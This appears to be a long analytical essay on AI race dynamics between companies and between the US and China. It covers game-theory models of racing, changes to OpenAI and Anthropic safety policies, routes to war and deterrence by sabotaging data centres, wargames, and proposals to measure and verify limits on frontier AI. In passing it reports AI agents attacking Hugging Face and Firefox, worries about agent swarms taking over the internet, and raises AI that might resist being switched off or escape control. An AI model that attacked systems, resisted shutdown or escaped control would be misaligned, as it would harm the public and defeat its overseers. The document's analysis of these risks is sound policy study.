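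Firms might still race at 0.05, even though both would prefer to slow down together, because slowing down alone reduces a firm's profits too much to be worthwhile. A firm that paces for a year instead of racing ends up with 0.6 units less capability. If its rival keeps racing, this lowers its later profits by about 6 percent (0.6 × 0.10). If the rival slows down too, the firm regains about 2.4 percent (0.6 × 0.04) because it faces a weaker competitor, so its net loss is about 3.6 percent. A year at the safety threshold avoids roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster, which is worth a 3.6 percent loss but not a 6 percent one.

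That calculation applies only if the firm that slows down alone is ahead. If the two firms are level, the rival becomes the new leader and creates the same danger as before, so the firm that slows down gives up profit without gaining any safety. If the hazard is above 0.06, a firm that is ahead prefers to slow down even if its rival is determined to race, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

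The middle region is a stag hunt that plays out over time. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits at the threshold for the follower to catch up, and then they advance together. The leader gives up its lead only because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level.

In the lowest region, both firms prefer racing, so they face no dilemma. But they count only their own lost profits. A hazard of 0.02 means an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years if they race, and people who would suffer the disaster without sharing the profits might reasonably object. If the firms also counted other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

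Restraint is also harder to justify when it starts late. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 but both firms are already above the threshold. They have to pause completely while safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. With these numbers, both firms do better to keep racing unless safety research can close the gap within about two and a half years. Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive in every case. If g rose from 0.4 to 0.7, both boundaries would halve, to 0.018 and 0.03.

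### Hidden capabilities

AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race while its unaware rival continues to pace itself. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

If the lag is too long, the fear of starting a race no longer deters cheating. In the worked example, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 10.7 years at a hazard of 0.05, 2.3 years at 0.04, and less than seven months at 0.037, just above the first boundary. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where the case for pacing is already weak. With any lag, joint racing from a level start is also an equilibrium at every hazard, in the looser sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

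This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous, but the rivals have different options in the two models. In the older model, a team can only choose how much precaution to take, and it takes less when it learns that its rival is close. In the newer one, a firm can make its own restraint depend on its rival's, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful alongside an understanding that each side will slow down if the other does. Without such an understanding, publishing how far along each side is could make the race worse.

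### What companies have done with their safety promises

These models predict that developers will weaken their safeguards when they expect rivals to do so. This would be easiest to see in companies' policies on what they will do before building or releasing a dangerous AI system.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. A section added in April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom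 on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Its conditions are fairly strict on paper, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival is also weak, because a company can be slightly more careful than a careless competitor and still be careless. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had already shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, which would mean that its practice has changed as well as its written policy.

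Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

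Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes a collective action problem much like the ones in the models. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed its commitment because it thought the situation likely, just as players in a stag hunt race when they expect the others to.

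Anthropic may also have changed the policy because one of its thresholds was hard to measure. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI that can do AI research. A threshold is a poor basis for a pause if nobody can tell whether it has been crossed, so the company might have rewritten the policy even without competition. But a commitment to pause also becomes harder to keep when a company is about to reach the point where it applies.

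The new policy is stronger in other ways. It requires public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with some outside review, and the company says it is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Other commitments apply if Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are following similar rules. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep such commitments, so they are modest evidence that Anthropic sees itself in a stag hunt. Better evidence would be Anthropic holding back a finished model because its rivals had done the same.

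Law can limit how far competition pushes these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level without first adding measures that reduce it enough. OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable, but it now has to explain its process to regulators.

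### Chinese rivals or American ones

OpenAI's policy refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's to developers in general, so neither singles out China. The two companies' market positions suggest they were thinking mainly about American rivals. Chinese companies were still months behind in February 2026, so OpenAI and Google would have been the first to benefit if Anthropic had paused then. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation.

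Chinese models may matter more for OpenAI's clause. The clause applies when someone releases a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies. A model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which attacked Firefox, could eventually trigger it. DeepSeek's R1 also came out three months before OpenAI added the clause, though the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

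China's larger effect has probably been indirect. Anthropic gave weak regulation as one of its reasons, and American companies and politicians have for years cited competition with China to argue against regulation. If that argument helped prevent binding rules, it left each company to decide alone how careful to be, even though its American competitors would gain from its caution. No one can say how much stricter the rules would otherwise have been.

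Competition has very likely weakened at least one important safety commitment, since the company that made it said so. There is no comparable evidence from Chinese companies, but they have made few public commitments that they could withdraw, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they resist the pressure better.

### Where the models fit states badly

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited by treating each government as a single player with one goal. American leaders also compete in elections, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. In AI, private companies rather than governments choose most of the safeguards. Washington did not write OpenAI's clause or Anthropic's policy, and it could agree with Beijing to be careful while American companies kept racing each other.

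In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel have a single prize and end when somebody wins it. They fit a race to superintelligence much better than they fit China's effort to put AI into factories and hospitals. If Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first, the United States does not yet face the rival these models assume, one pursuing the same prize, although American leaders may act as if it does.

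Fudenberg and Koh's firms also have different goals from states. In their model, a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so progress by both makes both richer. Governments worried about security may care mostly about relative power. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.09 in the worked example represents this concern. The hazard above which joint pacing beats joint racing then falls from 0.036 to 0.006, because two countries that advance together gain very little. Racing is still an equilibrium at any hazard below 0.06. The range of hazards at which the two sides could end up racing even though both would prefer to pace therefore widens from between 0.036 and 0.06 to between 0.006 and 0.06. Governments preoccupied with relative power would gain more from an agreement to slow down, but would be no less inclined to race without one.

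None of the main models of racing includes sabotage or preventive attack, which are options for states but mostly not for companies. States can also hide their work better than a company that has to sell its products, so a rival could take much longer to notice cheating than the few months between training a commercial AI model and releasing it.

The models also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real governments may not. Suppose American officials thought the hazard was 0.05 a year while Chinese officials thought it was 0.02. In the worked example, the Americans would prefer joint pacing and the Chinese would prefer joint racing, even if each trusted the other completely. Evidence about the danger that both governments believed, such as test results and incident reports, might resolve that disagreement, but promises and inspections would not.

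## How AI rivalry could lead to war

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues distinguished three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China. A country might lose the race, the competition might lead to war, or people might lose control of the winning AI.

A war could begin if automated systems sped up a crisis, leaders misjudged who would win a fight, the two countries clashed over Taiwan, or one attacked to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. Such an attack would make sense only to leaders who believed that superintelligence, or something close to it, was coming soon. The other three could happen without that belief, and armed forces already use AI that could contribute to them.

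### Faster decisions in a crisis

In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the episode in September, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The intelligence was "entirely false", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

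Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) notes that the story comes from a single news investigation with four sources. The headlines about a near-war are speculative, since an interception might have ended in a diplomatic protest. Intelligence agencies also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. That dispute lasted weeks and ended with an inspection that found none.

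Still, the incident exposes a weakness in promises to keep humans in control of weapons. People were in control throughout, but the model's output had misled them before they made any decisions.

A faster crisis might leave no time to check. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, describes a "flash war" in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made American share prices plunge within minutes. An American system might mistake a Chinese exercise near Taiwan for preparations to attack and recommend moving ships and missiles. A Chinese system would detect the movement and recommend a similar response, which the American system would treat as confirmation of its warning. Commanders on both sides would then have minutes to decide whether to trust their software. Brundage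 thinks hotlines would be too slow unless governments had prepared for such a case.

Rendall and colleagues add that military AI could overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could manipulate it. They cite Kenneth Payne, who argues that a program built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A country is probably most tempted to automate if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. China, with a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, could come to face similar pressure.

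AI might also make crises safer. It could correct human misperceptions, help monitor arms agreements, or identify false reports before anyone acts on them. The effect depends on whether armed forces use the time AI saves to check their information or to act sooner, and competition pushes them to act sooner.

### Strength that is hard to count

Wars are destructive, so two rivals should usually prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained that rivals may fail to find such a deal partly because they disagree about who would win.

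Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would do 10 points of damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 40 points from fighting (50 − 10). Any split that gives both at least 40 is better than war. But if each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 60 points from fighting. No split of 100 points can give both of them 60, so they may fight even though at least one of them is wrong about its chances.

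AI could increase this kind of disagreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos and shipyards, but a country can copy software onto thousands of machines without any change visible from above. Rendall and colleagues point out that even AI's own developers measure its abilities imprecisely. Public benchmarks mostly test skills such as coding and reasoning, so they are little help in predicting how well either side's AI would guide drones while the enemy jammed their signals. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its command systems.

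Fearon, writing in the Perry World House volume, suggests that this last problem could instead discourage war. If neither side can be sure that its own systems will work, both have a reason not to start a complicated operation. He expects this only if the two are about equally vulnerable. A country confident that it had broken into its rival's systems while protecting its own would be more tempted to fight.

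### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China claims the island, and the United States arms it without promising to defend it. The dispute is decades older than the AI rivalry, but AI has made its outcome matter more to both countries, in different ways.

American export controls keep most of the best chips made in Taiwan out of China. The stricter the controls are, the less Chinese AI companies would lose if a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories. But American companies depend on those factories for nearly everything they plan to build. A Chinese blockade meant to pressure Taiwan's government would therefore also threaten the American lead in AI, and the United States might respond more forcefully than if Taiwan had no chip factories.

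Beijing could see an attack on Taiwan's chip factories as a way to slow American AI without striking American territory. The attack would do little to stop an American project close to superintelligence, because existing data centres would keep running. It would mainly reduce the supply of chips in later years, and it would badly damage China's own economy, which uses Taiwanese chips in many products.

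Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war, though they give this only a sentence or two and offer no estimate. Fearon writes that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But Chinese missiles already threaten those forces, which would be harder to hit if they used dispersed, mobile launchers. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. An invasion fleet crossing the strait would be especially exposed.

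AI is a secondary cause of the danger of war over Taiwan. It gives Washington another reason to fight and removes one of Beijing's reasons to avoid war, but there is no sign that it has changed what either government wants for the island.

### Attacking before a rival gets too strong

Brundage describes how AI might lead to a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming too powerful later. A government comes to believe that its rival will soon have AI that can disable its nuclear weapons or cripple its networks. Because AI progresses quickly, the government thinks it has only weeks or months to act, and strikes before it can confirm its suspicions.

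A leader who weighed the decision coolly would attack only if:

(fall in the chance of domination × harm of domination) > (rise in the chance of nuclear war × harm of nuclear war)

Suppose the leader thinks nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination by the rival, and that an attack would raise the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the attack would have to reduce the chance of domination by more than 30 points. If it had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's programme, the leader would have to believe that domination was more than 60 percent likely without an attack. Few leaders probably believe that today, but evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change their minds within weeks.

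*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive attacks. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of the revised study, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become may persuade leaders to take safety seriously, but it may also persuade them that a rival's programme is worth attacking.

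Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy an AI programme spread over many data centres, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority.

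*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing by using the assumptions of Americans who favor it. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China should be willing to take enormous risks to prevent an American victory. This argument works only if Chinese leaders share the same belief about superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American projects closely. For now, Chinese advisers' doubts about today's methods make a preventive attack by China less likely, but those doubts could disappear suddenly and leave Beijing little time to consider alternatives.

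### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons could resist even a rival with superintelligence, which would make the fear of domination much weaker. In his view, nuclear weapons matter because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If thousands of extra warheads and a vastly larger economy don't let the United States overthrow the North Korean government, an AI boom probably wouldn't either.

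To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either:

- **A disarming strike** would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy using decoys. Even a brilliant planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success.
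- **A perfect defence** would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, along with weapons that did not arrive by missile at all. A frightened country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed.

Hacking might disable a rival's command system for a while, but governments can disconnect the important parts from outside networks. Fearon also stresses the delay between an idea and a usable weapon. Even a superintelligence would need factories, tests and trained people to turn a design into an armed force, which would give the rival country time to respond.

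The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces seem more practical. Military planners have considered such attacks since early in the Cold War. China is more exposed than Russia because it has fewer nuclear weapons for an attacker to find.

Fearon makes the stronger case about a deliberate surprise attack, since a leader would have to risk losing several cities on an untested plan. He offers less reassurance about a crisis. He accepts that better first-strike abilities could make both sides more nervous, and that the measures a weaker country takes to protect its weapons could be dangerous. A government that dispersed its missiles and gave local commanders authority to fire them would be harder to disarm but more likely to launch by mistake. Rendall and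 colleagues similarly argue that fear of a first strike can make countries quick to shoot, even if the fear is unjustified.

Fearon's argument is also limited to invasion and coercion by force, so it offers little reassurance about software that escapes its owner's control, a problem on which he says he has no considered view.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the fear of domination to keep the peace. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other would retaliate. Under what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, neither country rushes to build superintelligence because the other would sabotage the attempt.

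The threat has several levels. A government first spies on its rival's AI projects. If one looks dangerous, it can have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the model's training. If that fails, it can openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. A country that expects all this has less reason to start such a project. The proposal is partly a warning to Washington that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would probably lead to extreme escalation.

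Critics doubt that each side could see what the other was doing. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war. American companies' security is currently weak enough, though, that China could probably learn a good deal about their progress. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that relying on weak security for deterrence is awkward, because AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but vulnerable enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage them.

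Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a country should attack. The best answer *Superintelligence Strategy* offers is to focus on "recursion", in which AI improves AI with little human help. A red line there would be sensible but hard to locate. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and it is unclear whether the line should be at 50 percent or 90. Anthropic has struggled to tell whether its models have crossed its own threshold for AI research, and foreign spies would find it even harder.

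The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that states have usually kept sabotage for wartime. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was one peacetime exception, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons.

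Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce this danger by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue that MAIM already describes the two countries' position, because neither would let the other build a decisive weapon. On this view, governments can choose only how clear to make their threats. Sabotage also would not need to hit hundreds of sites if it could ruin the one training run that mattered.

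These replies do more to show that a country would carry out small attacks than that such attacks would deter a rival. Covert sabotage is a believable threat because the attacker can deny it. But engineers who don't know their model was sabotaged will look for a bug, fix it and try again, so the attack delays the project without giving its owners a reason to stop. Open attacks would send a clear message but carry a much greater risk of war. Mazarr adds that the threat of attack could encourage a country to race faster, hoping to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked.

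Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow development and give safety research more time. Deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods would make dangerous projects easier to hide, and it could end in escalation, as could an unrestrained race. In the game-theory model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes that outcome worse.

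Sabotage therefore seems a weak basis for lasting peace, though governments may resort to it anyway. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that countries instead prepare to withstand a rival's advances, for example by making AI systems more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country has less reason to attack a rival if it expects to survive that rival's success.

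### What wargames have found

No country has fought a war over advanced AI, so researchers have used role-playing games to simulate one. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies as AI improves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 43 games over four years and found that advanced AI typically led to races between states or between companies.

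TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game is evidence that people who know the subject find an export ban tempting. Because the moderator supplied the link between the ban and an invasion, the game provides no independent evidence that a ban makes an invasion more likely.

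CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. Researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Random assignment makes the result more trustworthy than most, but the games concerned the AI of 2023 in ordinary government use, so the result is weak evidence of how states would respond to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

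RAND's exercises came closer to that question. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. This fits the CSIS result if belief in a decisive advantage makes people more aggressive but an ordinary difference in AI capability does not. But the RAND researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so the participants who held them may have been more hawkish to begin with.

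Other RAND games have a similar limit. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated meeting of senior American officials. Such a meeting can show how Americans might argue with each other, but it includes nobody to respond as Beijing would.

Researchers can run many more war games if language models play all the parts. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe one such game between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. Models sometimes escalate in these games, and League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows why. The cause might be the text the models learned from, the instructions they received or the rules of the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a model also acts as referee, its descriptions of events can push the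 game towards war. He thinks governments should use these games to find faults in military AI, but should not base plans on them without an auditable case that they are safe to use.

War games with human players have biases too. War on the Rocks, a defence website, notes that players tend to act when real officials would wait. The players' explanations of their decisions are usually the most useful result of a game, and the number of games that end in war is a poor guide to the real probability of war.

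### Whether loss of control changes the logic

In an ordinary arms race, a country is usually safer if its rival's weapons fail. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be different because if China lost control of one, the consequences could be as bad for Americans as for Chinese people, and vice versa. A country could therefore win the race and still be destroyed by the superintelligence it built. It would also have a selfish reason to give its rival any method that kept AI under control.

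Rivals have had reason to help each other with safety before. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. AI adds a new danger because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it might have aims of its own. A country that built more bombs than its rival did not have to worry that the bombs would resist being switched off.

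The argument changes behaviour only if leaders accept it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A leader who dismisses such views will see an ordinary race, in which going faster makes sense.

Taking the danger of losing control of AI seriously could also make war more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country's survival whether or not the rival controls it. The chance of losing control therefore adds to the harm an attack might prevent. An American president who thought a Chinese laboratory was about to release something uncontrollable would have a reason to bomb the laboratory even if China had no hostile intentions.

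Sharing safety methods would reduce the fear of an accident but leave the fear of domination, and might even increase it. If Chinese officials became convinced that the United States could fully control a superintelligence, they would have less reason to fear an accident and more reason to fear how Washington would use it. Hatz also notes earlier research showing that investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner.

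Rendall and colleagues are right that the risk of losing control of AI weakens the case for racing, because it makes victory less valuable, but it leaves intact the case for attacking a rival who seems about to win. A government worried about both accidents and domination would need to know either that its rival's AI was under control and would not be used to dominate others, or that neither country was building such a system.

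## Proposals to slow or limit frontier AI, and how they could be checked

In 2026, several groups proposed limits on frontier AI that might give rival governments some assurance about each other's systems. The groups included people at the companies that would have to obey the limits.

A workable limit needs something to measure, a threshold, a way to detect cheating, and a response to it. On roads, speedometers measure speed, signs give the limit, cameras catch offenders, and courts fine them. AI developers do not yet have an agreed measure on which to base a limit.

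### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

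By September Amodei wanted to start slowing frontier AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined an American law that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

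The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, then developers pause in the middle of the decade, when models match human geniuses, so that safety researchers can work on controlling them, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Even on this slower path, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

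On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

| Proposal | What to measure | Threshold | Detecting cheating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
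| Employees' statement | Left open | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Left open |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Several things, including AI's share of AI research | Speed limits on self-improving AI | Outside evaluators in each company | American law, if Congress passes one |
| Plan A | Chips and models' abilities | Models that match human geniuses | Tracking 98.5 percent of chips | Possible sabotage of data centres |
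| OpenAI's leaders | Perplexity, a score for predicting text | Depends on whether people can still monitor models | Left open | Left open |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair for now, because a company cannot break a limit that has no number. But OpenAI has published a measure and its own scores on it, so others have something specific to criticise.

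The response to cheating is the least developed part of these proposals. The sabotage threat in Plan A, which Fudenberg and Koh mention, has the weaknesses of any plan to keep the peace by attacking data centres. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for hard limits on AI, suggests using America's position in the chip industry. Washington would ask every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training above the limit. This would have less force in China, which already turns away many American chips. The simplest response is for the other side to start racing again, which needs no court or police force. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat deters cheating only if each side quickly detects the other's cheating.

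### What to measure

Perplexity comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and developers compare its predictions with what actually came next:

loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.51 if the probability rises to 0.6. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. These figures must be some form of loss, because perplexity as defined above cannot be lower than 1.

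Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) cites figures from his article showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

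Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier, and that they could change their measured loss by altering how they train or test. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, whereas companies normally want their models to do well on tests. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.8 at Anthropic. An agreement with China would need a shared test, in English and Chinese, that neither side could prepare for.

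The main alternative is to limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the largest training run so far at 10^26 operations and counted anything larger as frontier AI. *Keep the Future Human* suggests, as an example, limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. A company knows its training total before it starts, and inspectors can check that total against the hardware. Under the essay's rules, a distilled model's total includes the computing power used to train the model it learned from. A Chinese model distilled from Claude could exceed the limit even if its own training used little computing power. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to know whose answers the developer had used, which Washington and Beijing already argue about.

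Neither loss nor computing power directly measures what Amodei worries about most, AI that builds better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures reflect that danger more directly but are harder for a foreign government to verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation METR, finds that models' research abilities are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. A treaty would probably need both a limit on computing power, which inspectors could check, and tests of models' abilities to show when that limit was set at the wrong level.

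### Checking from outside

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. Verification is central to their draft because the two sides do not trust each other.

Counting chips is the obvious place to start, since only a few factories make advanced ones. Under Plan A, the two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips and keep them at audited locations called "whitesites". Whether that is enough depends on what someone could do with the other 1.5 percent. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, Huawei's site at Horinger, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would take about a year to perform 10^27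 operations, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take 24 days.

Suppose China had chips equal to two million H100s and hid 1.5 percent of them, or 30,000. A secret project would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^27 operations with them, and by then the result might no longer be very advanced. If China had the equivalent of ten million, hiding the same percentage would give the project 150,000, and it would need only a little over six months. Limiting hidden chips to a fixed percentage therefore gives less protection as the total grows. Inspectors would also miss any chips that were never counted, such as smuggled ones or those made in an undeclared factory.

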